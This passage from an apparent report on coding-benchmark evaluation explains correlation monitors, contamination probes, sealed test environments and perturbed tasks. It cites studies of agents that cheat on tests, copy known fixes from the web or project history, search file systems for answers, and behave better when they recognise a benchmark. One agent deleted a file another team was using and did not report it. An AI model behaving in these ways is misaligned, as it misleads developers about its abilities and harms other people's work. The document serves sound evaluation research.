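The average score rises by 20 points, while the correlation falls almost to zero. In the middle window, average quality is still rising, so the falling correlation gives an early warning. Five programs are too few for a real monitor, though, because a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.97. With 100 programs, the interval would be about 0.52 to 0.75.

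The correlation does not measure the average level of quality. If every program in the early window lost 20 points of quality, the correlation would still be 0.99, so a developer needs to track average quality as well.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a rolling correlation in a training run on legal questions. They rewarded a model for citations, legal terms and length, and separately checked whether its yes-or-no answers were right. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a final answer. Its responses had grown to fill the length limit, which may have cut the answers off.

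The correlation stayed near zero throughout, which correctly indicated that the reward was uninformative. But because it started near zero, a monitor that checked only for a fall would have missed the problem. The independent measure was also insensitive. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the reported accuracies imply that its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04. These results come from a single run and may not carry over to code.

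Jarmak recommends measuring the correlation on a fixed set of tasks, so that changes in the tasks don't look like changes in the score. The developer should choose the statistic and the sampling plan in advance, and calculate an uncertainty interval for any change. A fall in the correlation can have other causes, such as a shift in the experts' standards or missing data, so the developer should examine individual programs before concluding that the score has been gamed.

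### False alarms near the maximum score

The correlation can also fall when nothing has gone wrong, because most programs now score close to the maximum. The scores then vary so little that random differences in quality dominate.

Suppose each extra point of score goes with an average of 0.8 extra points of quality, and other influences on quality have a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, they account for variation in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 20 = 16. The correlation is then

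16 / √(16² + 12²) = 0.80

If improvement reduces the standard deviation of the scores to 5, they account for a standard deviation of only 4, and the correlation becomes

4 / √(4² + 12²) = 0.32

The correlation has fallen by more than half, although a one-point increase in score still corresponds to the same increase in quality as before. If every program gets full marks, the correlation is undefined.

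The slope, which is the average change in quality for each extra point of score, helps distinguish this from gaming. It stays at 0.8 in the ceiling example, but it fell from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.05 in the earlier series, where the scores were equally spread in every window. However, a slope is hard to estimate when the scores are close together. With 100 programs, the standard error in the ceiling example rises from 0.06 to 0.24. The developer may need harder tasks, which spread the scores out again, to tell whether the relationship has changed.

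A fall near the ceiling means the score has become less useful for choosing between the remaining programs, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law, but it isn't evidence of gaming.

### What a low cheating rate shows

In December 2026, Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Rates can vary widely even within one company, as Gray Swan reports 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

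Gray Swan's rates measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, not on coding tests, and some of its scenarios concern the side effects of an agent's work. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

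Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others would average 0.8%. Such a model would be a poor choice for work that resembled that scenario.

Other tests of the same behaviour give very different rates. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two existing benchmarks. The models cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie samples, but on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specification. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

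A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one planted task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate task that had a real flaw in its grading. The work covers few tasks and peralice describes it as tentative, but it is evidence that a low cheating rate on planted tests can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise them.

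Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. A developer who runs agents in teams therefore needs to measure cheating in teams, and to remove detected cheats from the shared record before other agents see them.

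## How can recalled or looked-up answers be told from solved problems?

An agent can pass every test with a correct patch that it did not work out. It may have recalled the human developer's fix from its training data, or found it during the evaluation, for example on the project's website. The agent doesn't need to touch the tests or exploit a bug in the scoring, so a check for tampering finds nothing. The score is still misleading, because a developer wants to know how the agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

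Hidden tests cannot show whether a model solved a problem, recalled the answer or looked it up, because identical patches get the same result however they were produced. Copies of the human fix have an advantage, since they also pass flawed tests that check for details missing from the task description.

This advantage first made OpenAI suspect contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this option might have been added around Django 4.1, which is correct.

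### Recall probes

In a *recall probe*, a model answers questions about a benchmark task without seeing the project's code. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, human fix and tests, and up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained, from "none" to "strong".

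GPT-5 had the fix, so its questions could reveal it. A second judge therefore checked every strong case for leaked hints, and OpenAI manually reviewed the ones it published.

One of these concerns a Django login issue, which asks that the program not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and most of that sentence. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition from the human fix, which stops early if the username *or the password* is missing. The hint did not mention passwords, although a careful programmer might have thought of them anyway. A case with Gemini 3 Flash is harder to explain without memory. Given only a task's identifier, it correctly described the issue, in which usernames could end in a line break, and reproduced the human change to the pattern that checks them.

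All three models could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks, but OpenAI published only examples, without a rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for SWE-bench Verified from a probe run by human experts. The experts split each issue into pieces, revealed them one at a time from general to specific, and checked each answer for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed evidence of prior exposure on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests.

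The 65% figure includes tasks on which a model only named an affected file or function. A model that knows Django well could often guess the file from the issue, as an experienced contributor could, so naming it is weaker evidence of recall than reproducing a line of code. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove the model never saw the fix, because different questions might have drawn it out. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

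### How much does exposure raise a score?

A model gains nothing from remembering a fix that it would have worked out anyway. If it uses a recalled fix on a share r of the tasks, and its success rate on those tasks is s₁ with recall and s₀ without, its overall score rises by

r × (s₁ − s₀)

Suppose a model uses recalled fixes on 18% of tasks and they always pass. Recall adds 1.8 percentage points to its score if it could have solved 90% of those tasks unaided, and 10.8 points if it could have solved only 40%. A probe does not directly estimate any of these quantities. It shows what a model can recall under persistent questioning, but the model may not recall the fix while working on the task. On the other hand, a model that remembers only the right file may avoid a long search and solve a task it would otherwise have failed.

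The effect also depends on how often the model saw the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair had the same training data, except that one also had benchmark questions and answers mixed in. For models with 8 billion parameters, the exposed model's accuracy rose as follows.

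| Copies of each question in the training data | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

These were general-knowledge and common-sense questions, so the sizes of the gains will not apply to code. But having seen a task before can evidently raise a model's score by one point or by forty. The fix for a bug in a popular project could have many copies, because it becomes part of the project and every later copy of the code contains it.

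### Overlap searches and canary strings

Researchers can also compare the generated code with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, splits each generated file into overlapping windows of 12 tokens and counts how many also appear in the original public project. Across 186 tasks, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs of memorisation.

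Small changes can make this comparison miss a recalled answer. A function of 100 tokens has 89 windows of 12 tokens. Changing one token in the middle breaks 12 of them, which still leaves an overlap of 87%, but renaming a variable that occurs every ten tokens breaks all 89. Code can also overlap without being recalled, since standard set-up code looks much the same everywhere. The method suits long programs better than bug fixes. The two lines that fix the Django login issue contain about ten tokens, too few to fill a single window.

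A developer with access to the training data can search it for copies of the benchmark, but Zhang and Stadie note in their review of earlier work that such searches miss paraphrased copies. Outsiders rarely have the training data. They can try to infer from a model's word probabilities whether it was trained on a given text, but these tests do little better than chance on models trained on web-scale data.

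Benchmark authors put unique markers called *canary strings* in their files so that model developers can find any document containing one and keep it out of training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these strings. The filtering catches only copies that keep the marker, so it misses the human fix in a project's own repository, which never had one.

### Scores before and after a training cutoff

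Researchers can also look for memorisation by comparing a model's pass rate on problems from before and after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench makes this possible by recording each problem's contest date. A lower pass rate on the later problems could mean that the model had memorised answers to the earlier ones.

It could also mean that the later problems are harder. *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, which describes a regularly updated benchmark, shows how difficult the two explanations are to separate. In 2025, the best result on its fresh issues was 19.25%, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified. But people had checked the Verified tasks for fairness, and the fresh issues come from many other projects. Among the fresh issues, the best agent solved 22.96% of those from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler.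 Familiarity with the projects might explain this four-point difference, but recalled fixes cannot, because all the issues were new. The remaining gap of about 20 points between the two benchmarks could come from memorised fixes, harder issues or stricter tests, in unknown proportions.

Another complication is that models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions only about world events that happened after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern that researchers usually read as contamination. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five over the same short period, the differences became small and statistically insignificant. Something similar could happen with code, for example if later tasks use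 newer versions of libraries.

Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in a model's score at its own training cutoff, compared with models that have no cutoff near that date. In a hypothetical example, the tested model falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the comparison models fall from 60% to 54% on the same problems. The later problems were evidently harder, which accounts for 6 of the 15 points the tested model lost. The other 9 points are the drop specific to its cutoff.

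On LiveCodeBench, this method found a jump of 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested. Memorisation is the most likely cause, because a gradual change in difficulty would not produce jumps at two different dates, each in only one model. Both models are old, though, and a jump measures the effect of memorisation only near the cutoff. Memorisation may add more to scores on older problems, which have had more time to spread across the web.

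The method also requires a reliable cutoff date. Published cutoffs are approximate, and Kadam reports that no developer of the leading open-weight models he tested states one. A release date is a safer boundary because a model cannot have trained on an issue reported after its release, unless the developer has updated the model since. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which collects dated issues automatically, compares models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025, and marks the models released after 1 March.

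### When there is no drop

A steady score across the cutoff is weak evidence against recall. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive programming problems, reports no sudden drop for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But it plots each model's average on all problems from a given year onwards, which smooths out a sudden drop. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year up to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025. With equal numbers of problems per year, the averages from 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 onwards are 53%, 52%, 50%, 47% and 40%. The 20-point drop between 2023 and 2024 then appears as a gradual decline in steps of less than 7 points.

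The wording of the questions also affects whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of questions from one collection of mathematics and physics papers. Three models tested on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the abstracts scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. Eight models tested on problems that a language model had composed from the papers' theorems scored an average of 2.2 points higher after their cutoffs. Having a model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the drop seen on the original problems. So a benchmark may show no drop even though its source material was in the training data.

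Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that scores and dates alone are consistent with any amount of inflation the scoring scale allows, including none, and that adding questions does not narrow this range. To narrow it, a researcher needs something else, such as a known cutoff or a comparison model that has not seen the answers.

### Old problems and new contests

Contamination can also distort comparisons between coding techniques. In Kadam's equal-budget comparison, described earlier, most techniques lowered the larger Gemma 4 model's correctness on HumanEval+, whose problems have been public for years. Kadam also ran every technique on 155 problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which is later than any of the models' cutoffs. The table shows the change in correctness relative to a single attempt, in percentage points.

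| Technique, with four calls | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism and revision | −11.1 | −1.5 |
| Planning before coding | −10.5 | +2.9 |
| Analyser loop | −9.9 | +0.8 |
| Retrieval of examples | −9.7 | +1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best-of-4 | −7.7 | +0.4 |

On the new contests, no technique made a clear difference to any of the four models. The margin of error is about 6 points, so a small loss could go undetected, but losses as large as those on HumanEval+ should have shown up. Every technique in the table raised Gemma's score on LiveCodeBench problems from after its cutoff.

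Contamination would explain the contrast if Gemma's single attempts on HumanEval+ drew on memorised answers that planning or revision then disturbed. But Kadam points out that a ceiling effect could also explain it. Gemma solved 96% of HumanEval+ in a single attempt and only 28% of the contest problems. A technique that broke 10% of the correct programs and repaired 4% of the wrong ones would lower a score of 96% by 9.4 points and leave a score of 28% almost unchanged, without any memorisation. Distinguishing the two explanations would require new problems that are as easy for Gemma as HumanEval+. Under either explanation, someone who had tested only on HumanEval+ would have concluded that these techniques make programs much less correct in general, which the results from the new contests don't support.

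### Closing off the answers during a test

Fresh tasks guard against recall, but an agent with internet access can also look up the answer to an old task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a June 2026 study of this problem by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An AI auditor read the records of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it in 63% of the successful runs. Most of the retrieved fixes came from the public web and the rest from the project's stored history.

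Cursor then repeated the benchmark without the later history and with almost no internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. Cursor has an interest in how Claude models look because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but it reported a larger fall for Composer, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

As with recall, the share of copied answers greatly overstates their effect on Opus 4.8's score. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, those runs covered about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. Assuming that sealing affected only those tasks, the agent still solved about three quarters of them when it could not look up the fix.

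Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages. The table shows selected models, each at its highest effort setting if it has one.

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
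| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment but by 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions depended on access that the sealed environment removes. Composer 2.5 also falls in the ranking, from ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the ordinary environment to behind both in the sealed one.

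The sealed score can still misstate how well an agent solves problems. It would be too high if the agent recalled a fix from training, and too low if the agent needed the internet for an honest purpose, such as reading a library's documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. The sealed results may therefore not hold for set-ups other than Cursor's. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later history from the environments they distribute, but Cursor was using older copies.

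Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in the same month because some models had copied fixes from project history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, replacing it with DeepSWE raised the index score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Copying may not explain the whole change, since the new benchmark has different tasks and SWE-Bench Pro also had many flawed tests.

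### Looking for answers that are not there

An agent in a sealed environment can still look for the answer, even though it can't find it there. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection, and none were in a public benchmark. The agents could read the code but not change it, had no internet access, and worked with a project history that stopped before the fix. Each agent tried each task three times.

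Nearly every model searched for the existing fix, and on 18 of the 20 tasks at least one model did so. They usually started by trying to solve the task and began searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the file system. More models tended to search on harder tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files.

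The models differed widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui's tables list suspicious activity by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine and by Kimi K2.7 on one. Kimi's one task involved a faulty build system, and Gui accepts that inspecting the installed software was a normal part of that work. Other entries may also be innocent, because Gui counts listing the machine's libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. The tables therefore show how often agents did something that could uncover the fix, but the agents' intentions are clear only where their written reasoning states them.

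Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The agents kept searching even where there was nothing to find, which fits that explanation. Khalifa and colleagues also showed in experiments that cheating learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. But Gui did not train any models, so other causes remain possible, such as a general tendency to try everything when stuck.

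The study also does not show that the agents solved their tasks without help from memory. The tasks were new as benchmark items, but Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM are public, and their current code contains the fixes. Gui counts recall from training as honest work. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg had received a fix for the bug and tried to download it. When the download failed, it designed a fix from the code it had, and it is unclear how much its memory helped.

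Claude Opus 4.8, which had retrieved most of its successful fixes in Cursor's runs, showed almost no such behaviour in Gui's, and only on the build-system task. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor found it in the same version. The two studies used different prompts and tools, and Cursor's agents could access answers. A low rate of searching in one environment therefore doesn't make it safe to leave another unrestricted.

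## What do perturbed tasks show that fresh tasks do not?

Fresh tasks rule out recalled answers, but a lower score on them may only mean they are harder than the old ones. A *perturbed task* is a known task that a researcher has altered in a controlled way. Most of the task stays the same, so a change in the score is easier to trace to the alteration.

Perturbation is especially useful when models have nearly solved a public benchmark. The best models pass about 99% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models. Their locked test environment stops an agent from looking up a fix, but the 99% may still partly reflect fixes memorized in training.

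### One task in three forms

An *answer-preserving* perturbation leaves the correct program's behaviour unchanged. Examples include renaming variables, rewording the description and reordering functions. An *answer-changing* perturbation makes a different program correct. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, give the example of a HumanEval problem about counting vowels. The table adapts their example to show what happens if a model writes the standard program from memory.

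| Version | Task | Correct result for "Apple" | Result from the memorised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `count_vowels`: count the vowels in a string | 2 | 2 |
| Answer-preserving | `tally`: return how many letters of a text are vowels | 2 | 2 |
| Answer-changing | `count_vowels`: count only the lower-case vowels in a string | 1 | 2 |

A model that still recognises the task will pass the second version from memory. An answer-preserving change therefore reveals memorisation only if it stops the model from recognising the task. The memorised program fails the third version because it outputs 2, the right answer to the original question. But a model that overlooked the word "lower-case" would make the same mistake without remembering anything.

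### Short problems

Early work measured how much small changes to a problem lowered a model's score, regardless of the cause. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 answer-preserving changes to HumanEval and MBPP problems. Some put typos or synonyms into the description or altered the function's name. Others changed half-written solutions that the model had to complete, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. The largest CodeGen model solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval problems but 12.8% when the descriptions changed. Changes to the syntax of half-written solutions cut its score from 54.9% to 15.9%.

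These drops are so large partly because of the scoring. Wang and colleagues made five random versions for each type of change, and a model got credit for a problem only if it solved every version of every change in the category. With ten types of change to the description, a model had to solve up to 50 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing each version would solve all 50 only 36% of the time. The scores are a useful measure of worst-case reliability, but they don't show how much a model has memorised.

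Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into 828 new ones, called EvoEval, and tested 51 models on them. On the five sets where the changes altered the correct answer, the models lost an average of 39.4% of their original score. Much of that loss came from sets meant to be harder. The loss was 78.1% on problems that combined two old ones and 58.7% on problems with extra requirements.

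The "Subtle" set is more informative because it makes one small change, such as the lower-case rule, and keeps the difficulty about the same. The models scored 24.0% lower on it than on the same 100 problems in their original form. The drop would have been only 5.0% if measured against all 164 original problems, because the first 100 are easier than the rest. Rewording alone lowered the scores of instruction-following models by 3–4% and slightly raised those of models without instruction training. A small change to the answer thus lowered scores much more than a change to the wording, as one would expect if models were recalling answers.

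Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, found a similar contrast in Qwen and Llama models. They changed one piece of logic in each reference solution and had GPT-5 write a matching description. On MBPP+, the models lost an average of 11.8% of their accuracy on the changed tasks and none when the tasks were only reworded. On BigCodeBench, a harder set, they lost 45.9% of their accuracy on the changed tasks and 5.4% on the reworded ones.

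The researchers also checked whether the new programs resembled the old solutions. Their index multiplies the average similarity, from 0 to 1, by the share of accuracy lost. Llama-3.1-70B lost 37% of its accuracy on BigCodeBench, and its programs had an average similarity of 0.24, for an index of 0.09. With an average similarity that low, most of its failures can't have been close copies of the old solutions.

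### Whole repositories

A real software project contains many more cues than a short problem, including its file names and the layout of its code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested what models could do without seeing those cues. They gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 did best:

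| Source of the issues | Correct file named by o3 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% |
| Issues from other popular projects | 55% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both individual tasks and the projects they come from. The fall from 76% to 59% within the same projects supports the claim about individual tasks, but the lower score comes from different, newer issues, which may point less clearly to a file. Since o3 also named the right file for more than half of the issues from other projects, much of its success on SWE-bench Verified may come from general knowledge of popular software. In another test, Claude 4 Opus was given only the code that came before each change. It exactly reproduced at least one changed passage on 31.6% of the Verified tasks, although some short passages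 may be easy to guess.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues kept the SWE-bench Verified tasks the same and changed how the projects looked to the agent. They made four answer-preserving changes:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.
- They reordered the functions in the files that the human fix had changed.
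- They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

For the renaming, software translated names in both directions as the agent worked, so the underlying project ran unchanged. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. Each result for a changed project averages three random versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

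| Model | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of prior exposure.

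Renaming hurt the agents' performance most, and rewording the issues hurt it least. Someone who had only reworded the issues might have concluded that familiarity hardly mattered. The agents also took many more actions. With all four changes, DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100 per task, and more than 80% of the extra actions were spent exploring the project. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix, so the extra actions would not have changed its pass rate.

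It is harder to say what the agents lost, because new names may stop a model from recalling a fix but also keep it from using its knowledge of Django, which is a legitimate skill. The new names would also slow down a programmer who knows Django well. They can be less helpful too, since "Ledger" is a less descriptive name for code that handles database queries than "Query".

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an even larger average fall on SWE-bench Verified, from 66.8% to 49.8% across eight models. But they designed their changes to make agents read more of the project. They routed imports through chains of four files, placed decoys near the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate files. Agents opened an average of 13 files instead of 5. A model with no memory of the tasks would probably have done worse too, so the size of the fall does not show how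 much the models had memorised.

### Separating memory from added difficulty

Perturbing fresh tasks in the same way gives an estimate of the added difficulty. Suppose a model has the following scores on a public set and on fresh tasks of matched difficulty:

| Tasks | Original | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Fresh | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

The *excess drop* is the difference between the two drops:

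(80 − 65) − (66 − 63) = 12 points

The model cannot have memorised the fresh tasks, so its 3-point drop when they are perturbed estimates how much harder the perturbation makes a task. Without memorisation, it would have scored about 65 + 3 = 68% on the original public tasks. The other 12 points of its 80% are then due to memorisation.

If we compared only the original scores, we would attribute 14 points to memorisation, and the error would grow if the fresh tasks were harder than the public ones. If the fresh score were 50% before perturbation and 47% after, the original scores would differ by 30 points, but the excess drop would still be 12. This calculation requires the two sets to be equally sensitive to the perturbation, but not equally difficult. Matching their difficulty makes equal sensitivity more likely, since a model that fails almost every task in a set has few successes to lose.

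Reading the 12 points as memorisation depends on four assumptions:

- The perturbation would lower both scores equally for a model that had seen neither set. This may fail if the public tasks come from famous projects and the fresh ones from obscure projects.
- The model has not seen the fresh tasks or their solutions.
- The perturbation stops the model from using what it remembers. If some recall survives, memorisation contributes more than 12 points.
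- Memory does not lower the perturbed score. An answer-changing perturbation can violate this assumption, because the model may write the old program for a task that it could otherwise have solved. The 12 points would then include harm on the new tasks as well as help on the old ones.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It compares Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs, with GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023. The answer-preserving changes included replacing names with synonyms and rewriting loops and conditions. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points and the excess drop calculated from it.

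| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 | +0.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 | +1.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.8 | −8.7 | −2.9 |

The first two results are consistent with the models having memorised the older bugs, but the third is not. The GitBug-Java figures come from only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, so the excess drops are very uncertain. The GitBug-Java bugs are also not fully fresh, because they date from before the models' training cutoffs or close to them.

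De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts at the original version. This can make scores appear to drop even when altering the bugs has no effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of many bugs, whether altered or not. Among the bugs it solves at least once, its average success rate on the original version is 15.4%. On the altered version it is still 10%, so the score appears to fall by 5.4 points. The bias is smaller for bugs that a model usually solves, as Claude did with many of these. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of attempts to choose the bugs and another to measure the success rate on the original version.

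Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 fresh tasks, created after the model's release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the four changes, whereas its score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 11.2 points with the changes. The excess drop on Verified is therefore 11.2 points, but the fresh tasks were much harder for the model. On Verified, it lost about 24% of its successes. Losing the same proportion of its 19 successes on the fresh tasks would mean solving four or five fewer, and chance could hide a loss that small.

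The number of actions is more convincing evidence. It rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the fresh tasks, so the agent relied on something in the Verified projects that was mostly missing from the fresh ones. Even on the fresh tasks, the increase was larger in widely used projects, which suggests that familiarity with a project can produce part of the effect even without a remembered fix.

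### Checking the altered tasks

An altered task may be harder than the original, or its description may no longer match its tests. As with SpecBench, a reference solution that passes the tests shows that the task is solvable, but not that its description is clear. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) obtained the expected results by running the altered code instead of relying on a model's guess, and discarded any variant that did not run or failed its new tests.

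Human reviewers can check the altered descriptions. For ReCode, five annotators rated the naturalness of a sample of problems from 0 to 1. The originals averaged 0.92, and the altered versions averaged 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP. In 90% of the sampled pairs, most annotators judged the meaning to be exactly the same. The other 10% remain in doubt, and they could explain a drop of a few points in a model's score.

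Four programmers compared the difficulty of Zhang and colleagues' answer-changing tasks with that of the originals. They judged 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be about as hard, and the rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a 45.9% loss of accuracy on BigCodeBench, although people and models may find different things hard.

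For tasks that combine several problems, researchers can calculate part of the added difficulty. *CodeWalk* (2026) includes tasks in which a model must fix several bugs in one version of a project. As in the earlier example of combined features, the baseline is the product of the model's chances of fixing each bug alone, which would be its chance of fixing them all if failures were independent. This baseline accounted for the decline of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but the stronger models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored below it. Since the baseline already allows for failures on the single bugs, the combination itself must have made the tasks harder for the stronger models.

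### Brittleness without memorisation

Some researchers treat a drop in accuracy on perturbed tasks as direct evidence of memorisation. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), five models predicted the output of repository code, and their accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points after a rewrite. The paper concludes that all five rely partly on memorisation. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) interprets drops on minimally altered programs as a strong sign that the benchmark had leaked. But a model may be *brittle*, meaning that small changes lower its accuracy even on tasks it has never seen.

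Wording can greatly affect whether a model solves a problem. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) reworded mathematical, logical and programming problems for eight models, which solved 44–64% of the originals. Choosing the best rewording of each problem after seeing the results raised this to 80–86%. Part of the rise may be luck, since a model with a 50% chance on every version would solve 87.5% of problems at least once in three tries. But if one rewording can make a model succeed, another can presumably make it fail, even if the model hadn't memorized the original.

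Zhang and colleagues found that training can make a model more brittle on tasks it was not trained on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reference solutions to some BigCodeBench problems and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original test problems rose slightly, from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its index rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The model apparently became more likely to use familiar patterns where they no longer fit. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct programs also improved accuracy slightly, but left the index at 0.08.

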